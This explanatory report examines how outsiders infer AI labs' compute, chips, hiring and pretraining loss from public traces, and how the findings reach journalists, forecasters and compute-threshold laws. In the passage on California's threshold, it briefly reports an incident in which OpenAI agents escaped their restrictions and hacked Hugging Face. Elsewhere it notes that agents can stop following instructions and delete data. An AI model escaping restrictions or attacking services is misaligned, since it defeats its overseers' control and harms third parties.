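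Researchers at universities and companies are more likely to obey the terms because they publish under their own names. Carlini and colleagues, for example, asked for OpenAI's permission before measuring the hidden widths of its models. In 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend or sue researchers who test models in good faith. Distillation has made it harder for labs to accommodate such researchers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because people often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

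### Measuring what a company's public pages reveal together

Each of these measures deals with one kind of trace, but an outsider can combine several documents that look harmless on their own. To limit this, a company first has to know what outsiders can infer from its public record. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, September 2026) proposes a way to measure this and to choose edits.

Al Ameen, an independent researcher in France, wrote 128 questions that a competitor or investor might ask about a company, on subjects such as hiring, suppliers and pending acquisitions. The main test used 16 invented firms, each with private facts and a public record covering 18 months. This produced 1,842 question-and-firm pairs with known answers.

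The obvious measure is the share of answers a reader gets right, but this mixes three things:

accuracy = *L* × *RA* + *G*

Here *L*, the leakage rate, is the share of questions whose answers the public record supports. *RA*, the reading accuracy, is the share of those that the reader answers correctly. *G* is the number of lucky guesses on the remaining questions, as a share of all questions. Suppose the record supports 20 of 100 answers, and a reader finds 15 of them and guesses another 25. The reader scores 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.25, or 40%, although the company has leaked only 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

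Al Ameen's own program answered 512 of the 1,842 cases correctly, but 465 of those answers were guesses, which it labels as such. Always giving the most common answer, without reading anything, was right in 479 cases. Of the program's correct guesses, 359 were "no", for example to whether an acquisition was pending. Companies rarely announce that they are not being acquired, so these answers scored as correct although nothing had leaked.

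For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six readers, who included four language models, gave a correct answer for any firm. This is an upper limit on how many questions can't be answered from the records, because a better reader might answer some of the 56. Adding the sixth reader lowered the count from 61.

Al Ameen's program combines hand-written rules, statistics and a small neural network that marks passages but can't write text. When it certifies an answer, it records the exact evidence and the rule that produced the answer. Of the 45 certified answers that could be graded, 42 (93%) were right. The language models backed many more answers with accurate quotations, but only 49–73% of those were right.

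The quotations often did not support even the correct answers. In a blind audit of one model, Mistral Medium 3.5, the cited text established only 42 of 156 correct answers. The problem shrank when Al Ameen added articles that stated more facts plainly. Anyone who uses a language model to study a lab should still check whether the quoted sentence implies the conclusion.

### Choosing edits, and what the test left out

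The program can also show which sentences reveal a fact. If a reader can infer it either from sentence A alone or from B and C together, the company must change A and at least one of the other two. Al Ameen's planner looks for a small set of edits that prevents every such inference, then runs the program again to check. It can't add false or misleading statements about important facts. Where possible, it replaces a sentence with a true but vaguer one, such as by changing "Board of directors" to "its senior governance".

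To test this, Al Ameen added articles that plainly stated facts about the invented firms, then tried to hide the 188 facts the program found in them.

| Edit | Characters changed | Found by the program | Found by each of four language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 188 | 114–158 |
| Vaguer wording (two facts deleted) | 12,612 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Deletion | 21,111 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Extra true sentences | 10,252 | 188 | 119–162 |

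Vaguer wording hid facts as well as deletion did with 40% less editing, and it leaves no obvious gap. Adding harmless sentences hid nothing. But each fact appeared in only one sentence, so editing that sentence was almost bound to hide it, as Al Ameen acknowledges.

A second part of the paper, on invented people, suggests that hiding facts by deleting records is much harder in the realistic case. When two records each supported a fact, deleting one left all 32 test facts recoverable. In another test, deletions planned against one method of inferring people's sleeping hours cut its correct answers from 21 to 13 of 32, but cut a second method's only from 16 to 15. A company that checks its deletions with its own program might therefore miss facts that a competitor's program can still infer.

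The program also misses many facts that a reader could find in ordinary prose, so it can't hide the sentences that reveal them. It recovered 188 of 235 added facts from articles with regular wording, but only 38 of 233 when another model phrased them in unfamiliar ways. Extra training raised the second figure to 64, or 27%.

There is little evidence from real companies. Al Ameen tested how well the program extracts facts from text about Apple and Palantir, then ran the full analysis on Apple. From 44 documents, the program answered ten of the 128 questions, and two answers were plainly wrong. Nobody outside Apple has a full list of correct answers, so the test couldn't measure accuracy. The paper did not test an AI lab, nor did it test its defence on facts about real companies, which often have several independent sources.

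Changes to what a company discloses can also be traces. Al Ameen cites the example of Luckin Coffee. Investors had estimated the company's sales from its consecutive order numbers, and when it began skipping numbers, people who counted orders over time noticed. A lab that suddenly makes its job advertisements vague could attract attention in the same way, at least from anyone who had saved the earlier versions.

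### The dispute over legitimate secrecy

The labs mainly argue that competitors and foreign states can read whatever researchers can. Anthropic's investigation shows that labs do use each other's public traces. Anthropic matched data from suspicious requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of another campaign with MiniMax's public product roadmap. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it. A competitor that moves this fast could probably also use early signs of a lab's methods.

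There is also a safety argument for secrecy. Anthropic warns that companies can use distillation to build models with advanced biological or cyber capabilities and release them without comparable safeguards. If so, publishing full reasoning text could make one lab's model easier to study while helping others build more dangerous ones. This risk could be real even though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing distillation.

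Critics answer that secrecy removes evidence people need to notice failures. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when a model works on its own, because the text is often the first sign that the model has stopped following instructions. A customer who sees only a summary may not notice the problem until the model has deleted something. O'Shei accepts that the reasoning text isn't always reliable.

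Labs sometimes release a model or product before publishing its formal documentation. While the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch. Until such a document appears, outsiders have to rely on the company's assurance and whatever traces they can find.

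Much of the disagreement comes from treating all secrets alike. The case for secrecy is much stronger for details of an attention kernel or a training recipe than for a failed safety test. Such details can save a competitor months and usually reveal little about safety, while a failed test may give a competitor little and can matter a great deal to the public. Some evidence is valuable to both competitors and the public, such as the data on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which the company redacted from METR's report. Inspection by an independent group is probably the best available compromise for this kind of evidence, although readers then have to trust the group's judgement and the lab still controls the group's access.

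### Traces that labs can't remove

A lab that releases weights has to include their shapes and enough settings for software to run them. It can withhold the training data and the commit history, but anyone can count the parameters and compare the weights with those of other models. It can't effectively hide the model's reasoning text either, because users run the model on their own machines.

If the lab wants the model to run well on release day, it also needs kernels and support in libraries such as vLLM. It can share the details with partners privately and ask them to publish their code that day, so outsiders still get the information but no early warning. Fewer people can then test the software beforehand, and the lab has to trust every partner to keep its code private until the release. DeepSeek instead did some of this work in public, which is how outsiders learned of MODEL1.

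Hiring is difficult to hide. A lab can recruit the first few members of a team privately, as Anthropic seems to have done for its chip programme, but it needs to advertise to hire dozens of specialists, and a vague advertisement attracts fewer of the right people. Even if the lab rewords its advertisement, the same fact may be available from several other sources, because the lab doesn't control what new employees write on their public profiles or what suppliers tell the press.

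Even running a website leaves traces. A company often proves to a supplier that it owns an internet domain by publishing a short code that anyone can look up. Al Ameen found 23 of Palantir's suppliers in such records, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Palantir's collected text had named none of the 23. Public logs also record websites' security certificates, along with the sites' addresses. By August 2026, these logs contained 483 numbered addresses for one Palantir service, up from 38 in October 2023. They also contained ten other Palantir addresses with names that appeared nowhere in its collected text. A company can hide individual addresses by using one certificate for a whole domain, but then anyone who steals that certificate's key can impersonate every site it covers.

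## What journalists, forecasters and governments do with the findings

Most people learn of an inference about a lab from a news story, a forecast or a government document, and its qualifications have often disappeared by then. For example, one can trace an estimate about DeepSeek's chips from a social media post to the US Congress.

### DeepSeek's chips and the House Select Committee

In November 2024 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote on X that DeepSeek had over 50,000 Hopper GPUs. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, which US rules barred from sale to China, and the weaker H800 and H20, which Nvidia could legally sell there for a time. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't discuss them because of export controls. News outlets around the world repeated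 the number. Wang didn't name a source, but Patel's estimate seems the most likely one. Replacing "Hopper" with "H100" made a stock of chips that might have been mostly legal look like evidence of smuggling.

SemiAnalysis corrected this at the end of January. It believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, as well as 10,000 older A100s, and shared these chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer. It published little of its evidence for these numbers.

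On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee's summary said DeepSeek had reportedly used over 60,000 Nvidia chips to develop its model and may have got them by evading export controls. "Reportedly" and "may" conveyed some of the uncertainty, but the summary didn't mention that half of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate were H20s, or that the estimate covered chips DeepSeek had access to, not necessarily those it used for the model. DeepSeek's paper on V3 reports 2.8 million chip-hours and describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would take about 57 days to supply them. Both chip counts could be right, since a company can own far more chips than it uses for one training run.

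The committee used other open sources too. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. The security firm Feroot had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. The Associated Press reported in February that researchers had seen no such transfer when they tested logins in North America, though they couldn't rule it out for some users. The committee nevertheless presented as a finding that Americans' data reached China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. The privacy policy supports the claim that the data went to China, but the evidence for China Mobile's role was much weaker, and the finding did not reflect that.

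The report also concluded that DeepSeek had probably copied US models through unlawful distillation. It based this conclusion partly on a statement from OpenAI that outsiders could not check.

Nvidia replied that it fully followed the government's export rules, and said in June that it understood that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on its reasoning model, R1. It reported training R1 on 512 H800s and acknowledged that it also owned A100s. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, although the web text used for its base model might contain some AI output. None of these replies accounts for all the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate, and both companies had an interest in the answer.

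### Compute thresholds in the EU and California

Some laws use training compute to identify models that need closer oversight. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a third rule in June 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Size of company | No minimum | Over $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
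| Main duties | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish safety plans and reports, report incidents | The same kinds of disclosure, plus independent evaluation |

In the EU, the developer has to supply the compute figure. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, though it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer can estimate compute from either chip-hours or parameters and tokens, as long as it believes the result is within 30% of the true value. Compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts under the AI Act, so a model's legal total can be higher than the figure for its training runs.

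The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and it can demand documents or test the model. An outside estimate could therefore start an inquiry, but the Commission would presumably want the developer's records before acting on it.

SB 53 has no comparable notice requirement. Developers work out for themselves whether the law covers them, and the state's attorney general can sue those that break it. An outside estimate might give the attorney general a reason to investigate, but the law gives it no special status. An employee who knows the real figure could be more useful. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill protects staff who report certain risks or violations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds such protections in most of the laws and agreements it compares, but not in New York's RAISE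 Act.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose their practices while letting government bodies verify the claims. According to the paper, the state still has to decide, among other things, which companies the rules should cover.

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on which threshold applies. Nesov originally estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Opus 4.x, then revised the figure to 0.73 × 10²⁶. Both estimates are well above the EU threshold, so the error makes no difference there. In California, Opus would count as a frontier model only under the original estimate.

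### Strong models below California's threshold

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so some models at or near the frontier may fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53. Anthropic is probably still covered if even one of its models exceeds that threshold, because the duty to publish a safety plan applies to the company. But the law requires a report at release only for models above the threshold.

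DeepSeek's V3, which helped to prompt a congressional report, is a more extreme case. Training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU threshold.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the law's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish now argues that the threshold can miss capable models, and that he blames it for leaving out an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish may be right about compute, but a lower limit might not have made the hack reportable, because SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

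David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted him warning that a bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most start-ups, though a successful one could grow enough to lose the exemption.

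On 30 November Sacks said that leading models used roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, about a hundred times the proposed 10²⁵ threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His figure was close to some outside estimates, including Nesov's 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest model of 2026. Four days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier models had used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. The largest models could still be near 10²⁷, but his comparison doesn't hold for leading models in general.

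A lower threshold would also go out of date. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then after about 15 months a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶. The EU is partly protected against this because it can designate models below its threshold. California may also rely less on compute in future. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The standards would need new legislation or rules to become binding.

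### How errors carry through a forecast

People debating how long an international pause in AI development could last quickly took up Anthropic's compute statement. backslashN pointed to a proposal called Plan A, which calls for publishing advances in training methods and relies on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier, so a pause could not last as long.

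A secret project running H100s at 40% of peak BF16 speed for a year would need about 24,000 of them to reach 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but only about 8,000 to reach 10²⁶, which would presumably be easier to hide.

But backslashN had turned a statement about most Claude models released in 2026 into one about Anthropic's frontier models "for the most part". Nesov checked the original and pointed out the difference in the same thread, which kept the qualification from being lost. People who put the number straight into a model would have missed it.

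Many models of AI timelines use effective compute, *E* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the physical compute used in training and *A* measures how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Forecasters estimate how fast *C* and *A* grow and project when *E* will reach a given level, such as the one at which they expect AI to automate research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *E* grows 12-fold a year. One forecaster attributes this to compute growing fourfold and efficiency threefold, while another thinks compute only doubles and efficiency grows sixfold. As long as both trends continue, they predict the same date. But if a power shortage stops compute from growing when *E* still has to rise 100-fold, the first forecaster expects that rise to take 4.2 years and the second 2.6.

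Overestimating the compute of recent models makes efficiency gains look too slow and can push a forecast too far into the future. If the estimates for old and new models are too high by the same factor, the growth rates are still right. The forecast date may also be right if the forecaster set the target level using the same inflated figures.

Release dates affect the estimated speed of progress. If a capability index rises by 10 points between two models released four months apart, progress appears to run at 30 points a year. If the lab actually finished the models six months apart, the rate was 20. For a target 60 points away, that changes the forecast from two years to three. A model name in a client's logs can show that the name was in use before release, but it doesn't show when training finished.

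Estimates of model size add further uncertainty. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai*, a LessWrong post, guessed from the memory of Google's chips that Claude Mythos might have 10 trillion total parameters and perhaps 800 billion active ones. Someone else asked why the commenter assumed about one active parameter in eight, when the open-weight Kimi K2 uses about one in 30. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, those ratios give 1.25 trillion and about 330 billion active parameters. Training compute would then differ about 14-fold, assuming the same number of training tokens per active parameter. The commenters hedge with words like "plausibly" and "might", but a forecaster who enters 800 billion in a spreadsheet instead of a range loses that uncertainty.

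### The labs' loss curves

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Outsiders had been unable to get these figures from any trace. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI measured how well each model predicted a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had reached 0.732. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

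The curve helped settle an argument about whether pretraining had stopped producing gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining still produced gains. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the sharp improvement began with GPT-5.3. People who said in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were therefore largely right about the models OpenAI had released by then, apart from GPT-4.5.

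Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, loss would reach that range in two and a half to four months at the new rate, or in one and a half to two and a half years at the old one. A forecast from this curve therefore depends almost entirely on whether the new trend, which is less than a year old, continues.

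Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, which also included unreleased models. Kaplan described loss as an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits on development, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan's article illustrates this with a comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
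| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason. GPT-4o and o1 had matching losses, as one would expect if OpenAI built both from the same pretrained model, which is hard to establish from outside the company.

The two companies' curves don't show which is ahead, because each company measured loss on its own code. A shared test set would not be enough to compare them. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 1,000. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77.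 That difference is almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5.

Comparisons within one company are safer but also have problems. Mowshowitz relays concerns that OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o might affect its curve, and that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test text is small. Nobody outside either lab has repeated the measurements.

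Checking the figures would matter more if limits were based on them, as Pachocki proposed. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of cheating, in which a company trains a model never to write the letter Z. The model's loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it would still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might need to read the training code and data to find subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues still support limits on loss, alongside other measures.

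Outsiders used open-weight models to test what such a limit might achieve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open reasoning models with the same base-model loss improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this applied to closed models, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov put the interval in the title, where people repeating the number are likely to see it. The biggest uncertainty, which the interval doesn't cover, is whether companies under a cap would behave like today's open-weight developers. Ivanov mentions this in the text, so people repeating the number are more likely to leave it out.

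### Anthropic's measures of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures of what happens inside a lab and gave a snapshot of the company's own results. The measures cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders can count research jobs, but they can't tell who or what does the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar point about public benchmarks, which can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

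Compute is probably the easiest of the three to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data for every job so that auditors can check the published shares. They argue that a basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%.

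A company also has to decide what counts as safety research. If it trains a stronger model to monitor other models, it could reasonably list the work as either safety or capabilities. The published split could therefore change even if the staff keep doing the same work.

For now, Anthropic reports these measures itself. It plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. This would improve on METR's visit, when Anthropic ended a check of how it splits its compute before METR had reached a conclusion. Much would still depend on what the evaluators could publish. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so readers could misjudge it even if they trusted the evaluators completely.

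### Benefits and harms of outside inference

Outside inference can lead a company to correct or complete its own account. Cursor credited Kimi K2.5 after a user found the name in its traffic. High public estimates of Claude's training compute also gave Anthropic something to correct, and McCandlish said the issue had become important enough to justify disclosure despite the competitive disadvantage. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four can be useful if it leads to a better figure, although people may act on the wrong one in the meantime.

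Analyzing a public source often helps rivals only a little, because a competing lab's engineers can read code such as FlashMLA themselves. Accidental exposures are different because an analysis of leaked code can spread details the company is still trying to contain. A lab's direct disclosures may help competitors more than either kind of analysis. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged that shared safety measures mattered more.

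False accusations of copying or smuggling are a more serious problem than wrong guesses about launch dates, which mostly waste people's time, because they can damage a company and influence export policy. Even a test that is rarely wrong will flag innocent developers if people run it on enough models. The PDF score that led to the accusation against Huawei's Pangu model had a high false-alarm rate in Chen and colleagues' later comparison. Accusers should ask the company for an explanation before going public, and publish the method's error rate with the accusation.

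Individual employees have less power to protect themselves. A commit shows a name and often an email address. A reporter who writes that an engineer "leaked" a model may be describing someone who followed the company's normal procedure. The name can also be forged, as it was in the commit that appeared to come from Vercel's chief executive. Readers rarely need to know who wrote a line to judge what it shows. A story can leave out the engineer's name and give the repository and the commit's identifier, so that others can check the evidence. Anyone who opens the commit will still see the name, but a search for the engineer is less likely to bring up a story about a leak.
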